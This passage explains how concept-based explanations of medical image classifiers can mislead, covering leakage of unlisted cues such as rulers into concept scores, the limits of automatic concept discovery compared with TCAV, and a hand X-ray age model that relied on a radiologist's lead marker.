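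The weights can also mislead because information about other features can leak into the concept scores. Suppose the list includes asymmetry but not rulers. The first part of the model gives asymmetric lesions a score of 0.9 if there is a ruler beside them and 0.7 if there isn't. Both scores count as "asymmetric", so the concept predictions look perfect. But if asymmetry has a weight of 5, the ruler adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 point to the melanoma logit, even though rulers aren't on the list.

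Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 closes this leak, but it discards differences of degree and may lower the accuracy. Rounding also doesn't help if the first part tends to wrongly label a lesion asymmetric when the photograph includes a ruler. Editing the ruler out of some photographs and checking whether the asymmetry score changes would reveal both problems.

### Why automatic discovery gives up the user's choice

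TCAV starts with a concept the user chooses, whereas automatic concept discovery produces a list of concepts that the user doesn't control. A typical method cuts images of a class into patches, runs them through the network and groups the patches that have similar activations. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) first finds a set of directions and then looks for words that describe each one.

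If rulers are missing from the list, the auditor doesn't know whether the classifier ignores them or the method failed to find them. De Santis and colleagues point out that discovery methods often miss concepts of interest, even when those concepts matter for the task. Nicolson, Gal and Noble add that the meaning of a discovered concept isn't always clear, and that a concept can be discovered only if it is visible in the images used for the search.

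Discovery methods are more useful for cues that nobody thought to test. Pahde and colleagues examined networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand. Concept relevance propagation showed that the networks used the letter, but SpRAy's clusters did not. An auditor should therefore try more than one discovery method and test each suspicious cue by editing it out of the images.
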